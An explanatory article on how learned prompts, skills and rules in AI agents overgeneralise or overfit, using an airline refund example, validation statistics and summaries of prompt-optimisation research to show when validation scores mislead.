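# Overgeneralisation of learned procedures: how to measure it and when validation sets reveal it

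## What it means for a learned procedure to overgeneralise

Overgeneralisation means applying a learned procedure to cases where it gives the wrong result. Young children, for example, say "hitted" and "gooses" because they have learned a real regularity of English and apply it to words that do not follow it. They eventually stop, and *Unsupervised Learning in a Framework of Information Compression* concludes from the evidence that they can do so without an adult correcting them.

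AI agents make a similar mistake. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and responding to the results, and some agents keep what they learn from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a skill that an agent distils from one successful run and later replays in a situation it no longer fits. Testing the skill on held-back cases first is only a partial safeguard, because a procedure can score 95% on them and still be wrong about a whole class of cases that turn up in use.

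### Procedures, instances and scores

A procedure is anything learned that determines how a system acts on many instances. An instance is one concrete case, such as a question, a customer's ticket or a planning problem. Prompts, single rules, skills and policies are all procedures. A skill is a reusable written or coded procedure that sits in an agent's context, and a policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. These categories overlap. For example, *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) defines a skill as a natural-language policy that enters the agent's context before the agent starts work.

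*SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of agent skills, splits a skill into four parts. An applicability condition C takes the situation and the goal and returns 1 (use the skill) or 0 (don't use it). A policy π chooses the actions, a termination condition T ends the run, and an interface R lets other programs call the skill. Breadth is a property of C. A skill is too broad if C returns 1 on an instance where π gives the wrong result, and too narrow if C returns 0 where π would have been right. A prompt usually has no separate C. It is in the context on every task, and any limits on its use are scattered through its wording.

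To talk about scores, write r(p, x) for the score of procedure p on instance x, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the instances come from some distribution D. The true score of p is its average over everything D could supply:

J(p, D) = the expected value of r(p, x) for x drawn from D

Nobody observes this number directly. What one can observe is the score on n particular instances:

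Ĵₙ(p) = [r(p, x₁) + … + r(p, xₙ)] / n

*GraphSkillEvo* (2026) scores skills with the same average and uses three data sets for different purposes. The system learns the procedure from the training set. The validation set is kept out of learning and used to choose among candidate procedures. The test set is used for neither learning nor choosing, and the experimenter evaluates on it once, at the end.

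Most programs for improving procedures run the same loop, which uses a validation set to decide whether to keep each change. The agent works through a batch of training tasks with its current procedure. A second model reads the logs and proposes a change, such as an extra rule. The agent then runs the validation tasks with the changed procedure, and an acceptance rule decides whether the change stays. In SkillOpt, the changed skill must score strictly higher than the current one on the validation set. The loop repeats from the version that was kept, and after some number of rounds the program returns the version with the best validation score. A prompt optimiser is a program that does this to a prompt. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes today's skill, harness and model optimisers alike as propose-verify-accept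 loops (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it). SkillOpt also shows the proposing model which edits failed and how far each one lowered the score, so validation results influence later proposals as well as which changes are accepted.

The generalisation gap is the score on instances used in learning or selection minus the score on new ones. For policies, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected return (total reward) in the training contexts minus that in the test contexts. A small gap does not prove that a procedure is good. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports policies with small gaps and poor test scores, because they did badly on the training levels too. It also proposes an "over-generalisation gap", the return on levels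 that a generator produced during training minus the return on the original training levels. This gap detects training levels drifting away from the intended task, which is a different problem from a learned rule being applied too widely.

### A refund rule that passes

Suppose an airline refunds any ticket cancelled within 24 hours of purchase, as long as the customer hasn't flown any part of it. An agent studies past tickets and writes down the rule "refund any ticket cancelled within 24 hours". None of the tickets it studied was partly flown, so nothing in them contradicts the rule. The validation set holds 60 more tickets, and none of those was partly flown either. The agent gets 57 right, so Ĵ₆₀ = 57/60 = 95%. The three misses have some unrelated cause, such as a misread time zone.

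In use, one ticket in ten is partly flown and cancelled inside the 24 hours, and the agent wrongly refunds every one of these. Suppose that its true score on all the other tickets is exactly the 95% that validation suggested. Its accuracy in use is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%

The generalisation gap is 9.5 points. The score of 95% is correct for tickets that nobody has started to use, but the airline also handles other tickets.

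Rules like this are common in agent benchmarks. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, allows an agent to cancel a booking made in the last 24 hours. It also allows cancellation when the airline has cancelled the flight, when it is a business flight, or when the customer's insurance covers the reason. But if the customer has already flown any portion of the trip, the agent must transfer the customer instead of cancelling. The booking software does not check any of these conditions, so a wrong cancellation goes through. An agent that had learned to cancel if and only if the booking was less than a day old would therefore wrongly cancel trips already under way and wrongly refuse the holder of a week-old business ticket.

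### Too broad and too narrow

Turning away the business traveller is undergeneralisation, which means failing to apply a learned procedure to unseen instances where it would be right. People often confuse undergeneralisation with overfitting, which means fitting the instances used in learning or selection better than new ones. If the refund agent had kept a list of the tickets it had studied and the correct decision for each, instead of a rule, the list would be perfect on the training set and useless for any other ticket. It would overfit by being too narrow. The 24-hour rule also fits the training set better than the tickets in use, but it overfits by being too broad, because it omits a condition that happened to hold throughout the sample. Advice to "write more general rules" would improve the list but not the 24-hour rule.

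An accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Out of 1,000 tickets, the agent with the 24-hour rule decides 855 correctly, loses the airline's money by wrongly refunding 100 that were partly flown, and makes 45 time-zone errors. An agent that refuses 145 refunds customers were owed, and makes no other mistakes, has the same accuracy of 85.5%. Tightening the conditions for a refund would help the first agent but not the second.

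A model can reach a correct answer through the wrong rule, and scoring only its answers will not reveal this. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule along with their answer. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest shapes, with ties broken by the number used to encode each colour. This rule fits every demonstration but gives the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule about the second-smallest of the least frequent values, which also fits the demonstrations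 and happens to give the right answer. With the puzzles in text form, about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. The comparison with people is rough, since the team could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may pick the intended rule more often.

Agents that learn from their own experience show both errors. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the lessons that agents wrote after failed tasks. One agent had turned "go back before a new search" into a lesson to always go back from a results page, losing the condition much as the refund rule does. Such distortions, where a lesson loses its conditions or gains unwarranted certainty, appeared in 20% to 35% of the updates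 they reviewed, depending on the model and the task. When they kept only the lessons that a human had checked and found correct, agents in all five set-ups recovered somewhat more of the tasks that the lessons came from. On unseen tasks, the final scores in four of the five were no better than with no lessons, because the lessons stayed tied to the particular steps of the original task. These agents learned only from failures and never saw a verdict on their work, so the distortion rates are probably higher than for agents in general, but other agents' lessons can also be correct and still too narrow to help on other tasks.

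An over-broad lesson is sometimes worth narrowing instead of discarding. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that lessons from a single episode often helped on tasks with the same pattern but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Vague lessons did the most harm. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and narrowing the conditions for applying it kept much of the benefit.

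Learning classifier systems, a branch of machine learning that goes back to the 1970s, offer a way to define how broad a procedure should be. They use rules with conditions such as 1#1, where # is a wildcard, so that the condition matches both 111 and 101. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes a rule as maximally general when it covers as many situations as possible in which the same action earns the same reward, and as over general when it covers so many that the reward starts to vary. By this definition, a procedure should be as broad as it can be while the reward stays the same. A symptom of overgeneralisation is that results differ sharply between kinds of instance within the procedure's scope, as with the refund rule, which scores 95% on one kind of ticket and 0% on another.

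### Why a pass can mislead

Write V for the distribution that the validation instances come from and U for the distribution in use. The amount by which a validation score flatters a procedure splits into two parts:

Ĵₙ(p) − J(p, U) = [Ĵₙ(p) − J(p, V)] + [J(p, V) − J(p, U)]

The first bracket is the error in the validation score as an estimate of the procedure's true score on the kinds of instance that the validation set represents. There is some chance error whenever n is finite, and selection adds more, because a program that keeps the best of many candidates tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. The second bracket, which reflects coverage, is the difference between that true score and the procedure's true score on the mixture of instances found in use.

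In the refund example, the first bracket is zero and coverage accounts for all 9.5 points. If the agent's true score on unflown tickets were only 90%, its 57 out of 60 would be partly luck (a result at least this good comes up about one time in seven), and accuracy in use would fall to 0.9 × 90% = 81%. The validation report would still show 95%, overstating accuracy in use by 14 points, 5 from chance and 9 from coverage.

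*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) makes a split of this kind for image classifiers, with a further term for sampling error in the new test set. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known benchmarks, following the original recipes as closely as they could, and accuracy on the new ImageNet images fell by 11 to 14 points. Sampling error is too small to explain this, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point either way. Selection, from years of tuning models on the same images, does not explain it either. It would have left later models with little gain on the new images, but each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which puts most of the drop in the second bracket.

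Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in skill optimisers. Their optimisers learned sixteen skills using validation sets of at most 30 tasks. On the test set, these skills beat the hand-written starting skill by an average of 0.1 points. The researchers also showed that selection alone could have produced the validation gains.

To reduce errors from chance and selection, one can use more validation instances, run each of them several times, try fewer candidates, or confirm the winner on fresh instances. None of these steps fixes poor coverage. If the airline had validated on 6,000 unflown tickets instead of 60, it would have had a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Even a handful of partly flown tickets would have exposed the rule, since it fails on all of them. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) requires a validation set to be independent of the training data and large enough. Both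 requirements are sound, but the 6,000 unflown tickets would meet them and still miss the failure.

Rare kinds of instance complicate the division a little. If only one ticket in a hundred were partly flown, a fair random sample of 60 would more often than not contain none. Their absence from the validation set would then be bad luck, and a larger sample would fix it. In the example, though, a fair sample of 60 would contain about six, so their complete absence suggests a problem with how the tickets were collected. A test set from the same collection will not reveal this. The airline could score the rule once, on 60 tickets that the agent had never seen, and get about 95% again.

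## How prompts and skills learned from examples overfit

Systems that write their own prompts and skills often learn from a few dozen examples, and they can write a lot of text about those examples. Some of this text describes a procedure that works on other examples, while the rest records peculiarities of the sample and can remain after many rounds of editing.

### From a failed case to a new instruction

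A reflective prompt optimiser asks a language model to study failed runs and rewrite the prompt accordingly. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely copied design of this kind. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) leaves the model's weights alone and edits only prompts. It splits its examples into a feedback set, which supplies the failures, and a validation set. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and works in rounds:

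1. The program picks a prompt from the pool. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere, and favours those with the top score on many validation instances.
2. It runs the system with that prompt on a small batch from the feedback set and records the reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. A feedback function scores each run and adds an explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of failed requirements.
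4. A reflection model receives the prompt, the recorded runs, the scores and the explanations, and writes a revised prompt.
5. The system runs the same batch again. If the score rises, the revised prompt joins the pool, and the program scores it on every validation instance.

When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

Instance-specific text enters at step 4, because the reflection model works from complete examples. One of the evolved prompts is for writing search queries when a question needs facts from several documents. It started as a single line and is now mostly general advice, such as to search for missing facts instead of rephrasing the question. But for cases where a summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, it suggests the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which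 almost certainly comes from a training question. This does no harm here, since it only illustrates a general rule, but an optimiser can just as easily turn such a detail into a rule of its own.

Step 5 does little to keep such rules out. It tests the edit on the same batch that led to it, so a rule that only fixes those few cases will pass. Validation scoring comes later, and a prompt with the best score on just one validation instance can stay in the pool and become the starting text for new prompts.

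Leftover text can do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that lowered accuracy while leaving the task description intact. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder for the answer. Ordinary leftovers should do much less harm, because GEPA had searched for damaging text, but irrelevant sentences can change how a model responds to the relevant ones.

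Overfitting to the examples is a problem only if the prompt or skill will be used on other tasks. Agrawal and colleagues wanted fast code for a fixed set of tasks, so they deliberately used those tasks for both feedback and validation. On one type of chip, the code GEPA found used 30.5% of the chip's vector capacity on average, compared with 26.9% for code written using a single prompt for all the tasks.

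### Prompts that grow and rules that narrow

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call the harmful case prompt distributional overfitting. They measure the generalisation gap in terms of the average loss L (for right-or-wrong answers, the error rate), with new instances from a distribution D′ that differs from the training data:

Δ(p; D′) = L(p, D′) − L(p, D_train)

Under their definition, overfitting occurs when optimisation lowers the training loss while the gap Δ grows. This is a little too broad. If training error falls from 30% to 10% and error on the new task falls from 40% to 30%, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, even though the prompt has improved on both. A more informative test is whether the optimised prompt does worse on the new task than the prompt it started from.

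Fu and colleagues link the problem to two changes in the text, which they combine in a measure of inefficiency:

I(p) = (length of p in tokens) × (1 − average scope of its rules)

A rule's scope is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how relevant the rule is across the inputs the prompt should handle. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" has a wide scope, and a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a narrow one. A 160-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 would have an inefficiency of 32, and a 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 would have an inefficiency of 175. These scopes are invented for illustration. TextReg counts tokens exactly, but it asks a language model whether an edit has made the rules narrower instead of computing these numbers.

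The remedy adds three steps to the usual loop. First, a model sorts each piece of feedback into general rules, patches for particular cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It consults a bank of earlier rules, because a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to be general. Second, after each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or its rules have narrowed. If so, it writes an instruction to compress or generalise. Third, the next rewrite follows that instruction as far as possible while keeping the correction the task needs.

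Fu and colleagues tested this on logical deduction puzzles, which involve working out the order of objects from clues, and tracking puzzles, which involve following objects through a series of swaps. The optimisers learned from puzzles with three objects, using 36 training samples over 12 steps, and the team then tested the resulting prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects. The comparison method, TextGrad, also rewrites prompts from written feedback but does nothing to limit their length or narrowness. The scores below are percentages of puzzles solved correctly, averaged over four small open models.

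| Prompt | Deduction, 5 objects | Deduction, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| TextGrad, choosing among eight rewrites | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

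On held-out deduction puzzles with three objects, TextGrad's prompts scored 92.2%, compared with 91.0% for the starting prompt and 91.5% for TextReg's. Anyone choosing by that score would have picked TextGrad, but its prompts did worse than the fixed prompt on larger puzzles. As with the refund rule, the problem was coverage, because the held-out score accurately measured performance on three-object puzzles but didn't cover larger ones. On tracking puzzles, by contrast, TextGrad gained about five points on the held-out three-object set and also beat the fixed prompt on larger puzzles, though by less than TextReg did.

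The change in puzzle size may not explain the whole drop in deduction scores. The three-object scores come from the model that ran the prompts during optimisation, while the scores on larger puzzles come from four different models. On the larger puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did about as well as the fixed prompt with two of those models, and nearly all of the loss came from the other two, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5 Mini. Some of the text that TextGrad added may have suited one model and confused others.

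A validation set from the source task can mislead a designer. In one ablation, the team removed TextReg's check on length and narrowing. Accuracy on held-out source puzzles, which had three objects, rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, but accuracy on larger puzzles fell. A designer who tuned TextReg only on three-object puzzles would have switched the check off.

TextReg is designed to catch rules that are too narrow. It protects much less against rules that are too broad, because scope measures how often a rule is relevant, not how often it is right. The airline's 24-hour refund rule has a wide scope, but the exception it lacks is narrow, so a filter for narrow patches might discard that exception. TextReg does allow special cases that the task needs, but only if the need is evident in the training instances.

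### Skills that do worse than no skill

Skills can overfit in the same way, and they contain more text than prompts. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked skills through successive versions and found that scores on the observed cases rose while scores on held-out tasks did not keep up. It compared two earlier methods, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, on four benchmarks with five models each. All 40 skills scored lower on the test set than on the training set, by between 0.6 and 26.7 points. SkillOpt's skills also kept getting longer on every benchmark.

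The size of the gap is a poor guide to whether a skill helps. The largest gap, 26.7 points, came from a SkillOpt skill for research-level mathematics questions with the model Qwen-3.6-plus, but that skill raised the test score from 17.6% to 30.4%. On BFCL-v4, a benchmark of function calling over several turns, SkillOpt's skill for Qwen-3.7-max had a gap of only 9.0 points but lowered the test score from 49.3% to 32.7%. Trace2Skill's skill for the same model lowered it to 38.0%. With Qwen-3.6-plus, scores fell further, from 50.7% with no skill to 31.3% with SkillOpt's skill and 24.0% with Trace2Skill's. Of the 40 skills, only these four scored lower than the same model with no skill.

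Overfitting explains only part of these losses. A test score of 32.7% and a gap of 9.0 points imply a training score of about 41.7%, which is below the 49.3% that Qwen-3.7-max scored on the test set without a skill. Unless the training tasks were much harder, the skill also lowered performance on the tasks it was learned from. Long instructions can lower performance even when they are not learned from examples. Of the 20 skills written by human experts, which were not fitted to a training set, 7 lowered the test score, including four of the five for function calling.

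The model that reads a skill can also apply it more broadly than its author intended. Lin and colleagues describe a starting skill for the mathematics questions that told the model to put only the letter of the option inside the answer tag, with no explanations. Qwen-3.7-max took this to mean that it should not explain anything at all, and in nine of the failed cases it gave an answer with no reasoning. The skill also told the model to prefer the strongest statement that the hypotheses support, and the model often picked the strongest statement whether or not they supported it. It got 8 of 35 training questions right, close to the 7 expected from guessing among five options. A revised skill told the model to analyse every option first and to check that each statement was neither too strong nor too weak for the hypotheses, instead of preferring the strongest. The model then got 13 of 35 right,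 correcting six earlier errors and making one new one. The same instruction may therefore be safe with one model and too broad with another.

SkillBoost diagnoses which part of a skill caused a failure, tries several repairs and rejects any that break too many solved cases. It beat both earlier methods in all 20 comparisons, and its test scores stayed close to its training scores, ranging from 3.8 points below to 2.5 points above. Even so, one spreadsheet rule it learned may suit only the benchmark. The rule is to compute every result in Python and write plain values into the answer cells, never formulas. This is correct for the benchmark because the software that writes the file does not calculate formulas, so the grader would read an empty cell. In an office, the rule could produce a budget whose totals no longer update. It passes on every training and test instance because they all share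 the same grader.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a severe case of overfitting with GEPA. Singh ran his own version of GEPA on hard arithmetic word problems with GPT-4o mini, using 30 training items and 50 test items. The seed prompt scored 62.4% on the test set, but the optimised prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. A handwritten prompt that told the model how to work through the problems scored 70.0%. Singh's explanation is that, with so few training items, a few similar failures can dominate the reflection and push the prompt towards a strategy that suits only them.

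The drop of 28 points, from 62% to 34%, is too large to be explained by the small test set, in which each of the 50 questions counts for 2 points. The training scores raise a more serious doubt. In the one run that Singh reports round by round, the seed prompt scored 33.3% on the training items, and GEPA's edits raised this to 40.0%. The seed's much higher score on the test set suggests that the two sets differ in difficulty or that the program scored them differently. Singh himself puts the seed's accuracy at about 33% when discussing how much room there was for improvement. If the scoring differed, the optimised prompts may have been no better than the seed, rather than far worse. The drop also did not recur in two other comparisons. On logic puzzles GEPA averaged 79.2%, the same as the seed, and with Llama 3.1 8B it reached 71.1% on the arithmetic problems, from a seed at about 70%. Singh's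 result is a good reason to compare an optimised prompt with its starting point, but it is weak evidence of how badly GEPA overfits.

### The case that prompts generalise

Many optimised prompts carry over to new instances. In Agrawal and colleagues' own tests, GEPA raised the average test score over six benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.9% with Qwen3 8B, and from 53.0% to 65.2% with GPT-4.1 Mini. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points when used unchanged. GEPA had a smaller gap between validation and test scores than MIPROv2, an optimiser that puts worked examples into the prompt as well as instructions. There were exceptions. With Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different lineages scored 28.2% on an instruction-following benchmark, while the unoptimised prompt scored 36.9%.

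*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, an earlier optimiser that used no validation set. OPRO gives a language model a list of past prompts with their training scores and has it write a better one. It found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on a test of school mathematics, against 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step". The prompts did overfit, with training accuracy often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. But the candidates overfitted to a similar extent, and an optimiser only needs to rank them. If every candidate's training score is 10 points too high, their ranking doesn't change.

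That argument depends on the candidates being alike. OPRO's instructions are mostly a sentence long and contain no details of particular cases. If a pool contains both a one-line instruction and a page of special rules, the page can fit the training set much more closely. Its training score may then be inflated by much more, so the ranking can't be relied on.

Statistical theory makes the point about room precise. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee from the 1990s, to prompts for image classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training instances,

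R(p) ≤ r(p) + √( [−ln P(p) + ln(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1) )

Here R(p) is the true error rate of prompt p on instances of the same kind as the n used to find it, and r(p) is its error rate on those n instances. P(p) is the probability that a language model, chosen before anyone looks at the data, assigns to the text of the prompt. For short, ordinary phrases, −ln P(p) is small. It grows with each added token, and unexpected tokens increase it most.

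The bound holds for all prompts at once, so it stays valid however many candidates the optimiser tried. This is because the probabilities of all possible prompts add up to at most 1. Only a few prompts can be highly probable, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the training set by luck. There are far more improbable prompts, so some of them will fit by luck, and the bound allows for a larger error for them.

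Take a 20-token prompt that gets 10% of its 1,000 training instances wrong. Suppose that each token costs 3 units of −ln P, which means a probability of about one in twenty, so that −ln P(p) = 60. With δ = 0.05, ln(n/δ) is 9.9, and the bound is

0.10 + √(71.9 / 1,999) = 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29

The true error is therefore at most 29%, with 95% confidence. The next table gives this bound for other numbers of instances and for a 350-token prompt, about the length TextGrad's prompts reached.

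| Training instances | Bound for 20 tokens | Bound for 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.18 | 4.34 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

A bound of 1 or more is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. This happens when −ln P(p) + ln(n/δ) + 2 is at least (1 − r)²(2n − 1). In this example, the short prompt needs at least 43 training instances for the bound to fall below 1, and the long one needs 656. Singh's optimisers learned from 30 instances and TextReg's from 36. With so few instances, the bound is vacuous even for a short prompt with 10% training error, so the failures do not contradict the theory.

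With plenty of data, the bound can be surprisingly tight. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, handwritten prompts had a training error of 24.3%, a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%. Akinwande and colleagues ran a greedy search that builds a phrase for each class one token at a time. When they randomised some training labels, training and test accuracy fell together, which suggests that the phrases could not memorise the wrong labels. But with only 20 images in each of ten classes, the search reached a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, and the bound rose to 63.4%. The memorisation result may not carry over to reflective optimisers, because a prompt of several hundred tokens can list exceptions one by one, while a few tokens per class leave little room for them.

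Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from small samples by changing P. They had a language model assign the probabilities after reading a short description of the task, which made sensible prompts for that task more probable. On a hate speech detection task with roughly 150 to 300 examples, they compared a search for accuracy with a search for the lowest bound. The accuracy search produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its −ln P was 83 and its bound was 1.63. The bound search produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1%, a −ln P of 17 and a bound of 0.468.

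On the test set, the short question had an error rate of 11.2% and the long one 14.1%, so the order reversed, as the theory would suggest. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the difference may be chance. The bound is only slightly better than the 50% error of a coin toss. The formula printed in the paper gives about 0.61 for the same prompt with 160 examples, which is worse than a coin toss, though still not vacuous. For small samples, the theory therefore supports a preference for short, natural prompts but guarantees little about any one prompt.

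### Whether shorter rules help

The term −ln P(p) is also a description length, the space that an efficient code based on the same language model would need to store the prompt. Merging ten special rules into one general rule shortens the description. If the training error stays the same, the bound tightens, so compression is an obvious remedy for overfitting.

Fu and colleagues' experiments only partly support the idea that longer prompts generalise worse. Penalising length recovered about a third of TextReg's average advantage over TextGrad. Letting TextGrad choose among eight rewrites at each step, with no preference for short ones, recovered about two thirds, so much of the benefit came from a wider search. They also tracked prompts over the 12 steps on the seven-object puzzles with two of the models. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, and accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%.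 REVOLVE, another optimiser, ended with the shortest prompts, at 131 tokens, and reached 43.9%. TextReg used 160 tokens and reached 47.0%, which suggests that the content kept in a prompt mattered more than its length.

Lengthening a rule can make it worse. When SkillBoost expanded one spreadsheet rule from 87 lines to 150, the new version fixed 20 cases and broke 23. Shortening a rule can also make it worse, by removing a condition that the sample never tested.

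Suppose the airline has 6,000 tickets, none of them partly flown, and that "refund any ticket cancelled within 24 hours" takes 8 tokens at 3 units each. If this rule gets 5% of those tickets wrong, the bound on its error is 10.6%. Adding "unless the customer has flown any part of it" might double the length to 16 tokens. The longer rule makes the same decisions on all 6,000 tickets, so its error rate is also 5%, but its bound rises to 12.2%. Both the bound and a preference for brevity therefore favour the shorter rule. The 10.6% bound does not cover partly flown tickets, and when those are included, the shorter rule gets 14.5% of decisions wrong.

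## Testing where a learned rule should and should not apply

A few partly flown tickets would have exposed the 24-hour rule, but they would not reveal a rule that is too narrow. A test of a rule's breadth therefore needs two sets of unseen instances: members, to which the rule should apply, and non-members, which look similar but which the rule should leave alone. Each set gives a rate:

inclusion = members the rule applies to / members tested

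specificity = non-members the rule leaves alone / non-members tested

Low inclusion means the rule is too narrow, and low specificity means it is too broad. Suppose the airline tests 50 unflown tickets and 50 partly flown ones, all cancelled within 24 hours. Leaving aside the time-zone errors, the 24-hour rule has an inclusion of 100%, a specificity of 0% and an accuracy of 50%. An agent that refunds only the tickets on a list of past cases has the same accuracy, but an inclusion of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

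Specificity depends heavily on which non-members are tested. If the airline had picked 50 tickets cancelled three months after purchase, the 24-hour rule would have rejected them all, and specificity would have been 100%.

### Why near misses matter

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed an idea that explains why the non-members have to be similar. The learner keeps track of every rule consistent with the training instances so far, a set called the version space, and eliminates any rule that conflicts with a new instance.

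Suppose the airline records three yes-or-no facts about each ticket: whether the customer cancelled within 24 hours, whether the ticket is unflown, and whether the customer paid by card. For each fact, a candidate rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. The correct rule requires a yes to the first two facts and ignores the payment method.

| Evidence, in order | Rules left |
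|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Refund: within 24 hours, unflown, paid by card | 8 |
| Refund: within 24 hours, unflown, paid in cash | 4 |
| 1,000 more tickets that deserve a refund | 4 |
| No refund: after 24 hours, partly flown | 3 |
| No refund: within 24 hours, partly flown | 2 |
| No refund: after 24 hours, unflown | 1 |

After two refunds, four rules remain: refund everything, refund if within 24 hours, refund if unflown, and refund if both. The next thousand refunds eliminate none of them. If a rule covers everything the correct rule covers and more, no ticket that deserves a refund can contradict it. Only a ticket that should be refused but that the broader rule covers can do so. The late, partly flown ticket eliminates "refund everything" but not the 24-hour rule, because that rule also excludes the ticket.

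The tickets in the last two rows are near misses, non-members that differ from a member in only one way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* describes a program that learns what an arch is. When a teacher shows it a structure that lacks only the support relations between the blocks, the program learns from that one example that an arch must have those relations.

Some overgeneralisation comes from limited evidence rather than careless reasoning. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short transcripts of games with hidden rules and asked them to work out the rules. In a variant of chess, one piece could jump to the mirror position across the nearest blocking piece. A model wrote that the piece teleports to a random mirrored position. The transcripts contained only legal moves, so they could not contradict a rule that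 allowed too much. In blackjack, a pair of different suits lost automatically, and a model wrote that any pair loses. Two cards of the same rank always differ in suit within a single pack, so only a game with several packs could produce the same-suit pair needed to distinguish the two rules.

Jin and colleagues also had annotators label the errors in failed reasoning traces from three models dating from early 2025. The annotators labelled 10% to 29% of the failures as overgeneralisation, depending on the game and the model. The most common error, at 40% to 61%, was doing arithmetic on things like card suits. The paper defines overgeneralisation as inferring a rule from a few examples without properly checking it. This could also produce a rule that is too narrow, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often rules came out too broad.

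Mitchell's method needs a fixed set of candidate rules and correct labels, since one wrong label permanently eliminates the correct rule. A language model writing free text can choose from a much larger set, including bare lists. For example, "Refund these two tickets and no others" fits the evidence in the table's first three rows. Near misses never eliminate a list, because it already excludes everything that isn't on it. A new member does contradict the list, but the agent can add it and carry on.

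### A hidden grouping behind a label

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, tested whether agents that learn from feedback find the general rule or just keep a list of cases. In their benchmark, CLR-Bench, an agent writes programs that count records, such as the flight segments on each department's expense claims. One instruction is to leave out segments in "review queue B8". The label stands for the airlines that founded Star Alliance, but the task never names this group. It provides only a note that each label stands for some real-world category, Lufthansa as one example, and a one-line description of every airline, such as "Airline based in Thailand".

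The agent then practises by submitting up to three programs. After each failure, it learns whether the airlines that caused the failure belong to B8. Thai Airways does, so the agent can eliminate narrow rules such as "European airlines", and ITA Airways does not, so it can also eliminate broad rules such as "national airlines". After each attempt, the agent updates its stored notes, which may be a prompt, a playbook or a set of skills.

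The test contains two members that never appeared in the feedback, such as United Airlines, and seven non-members. Qiu and colleagues took the non-members, where possible, from other groupings that also include the example, to make them near misses. The test also requires adding the departments' totals, whereas practice requires finding the largest.

The full benchmark has 20 chains of tasks in ten domains, including pharmacy reviews and port inspections. Each chain has four levels, and each level adds a rule with a new label while the old rules stay in force. The test at level k has five sets of records, called cells. In 5 − k of them, the only values that fall under the rules are the examples the agent was given. Each of the other k cells adds the unseen members and the non-members for one rule. An agent that applies every rule only to its given example would score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%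 at the four levels, or 50% on average. Overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, and the percentage solved of the 200 cells with unseen members is more informative.

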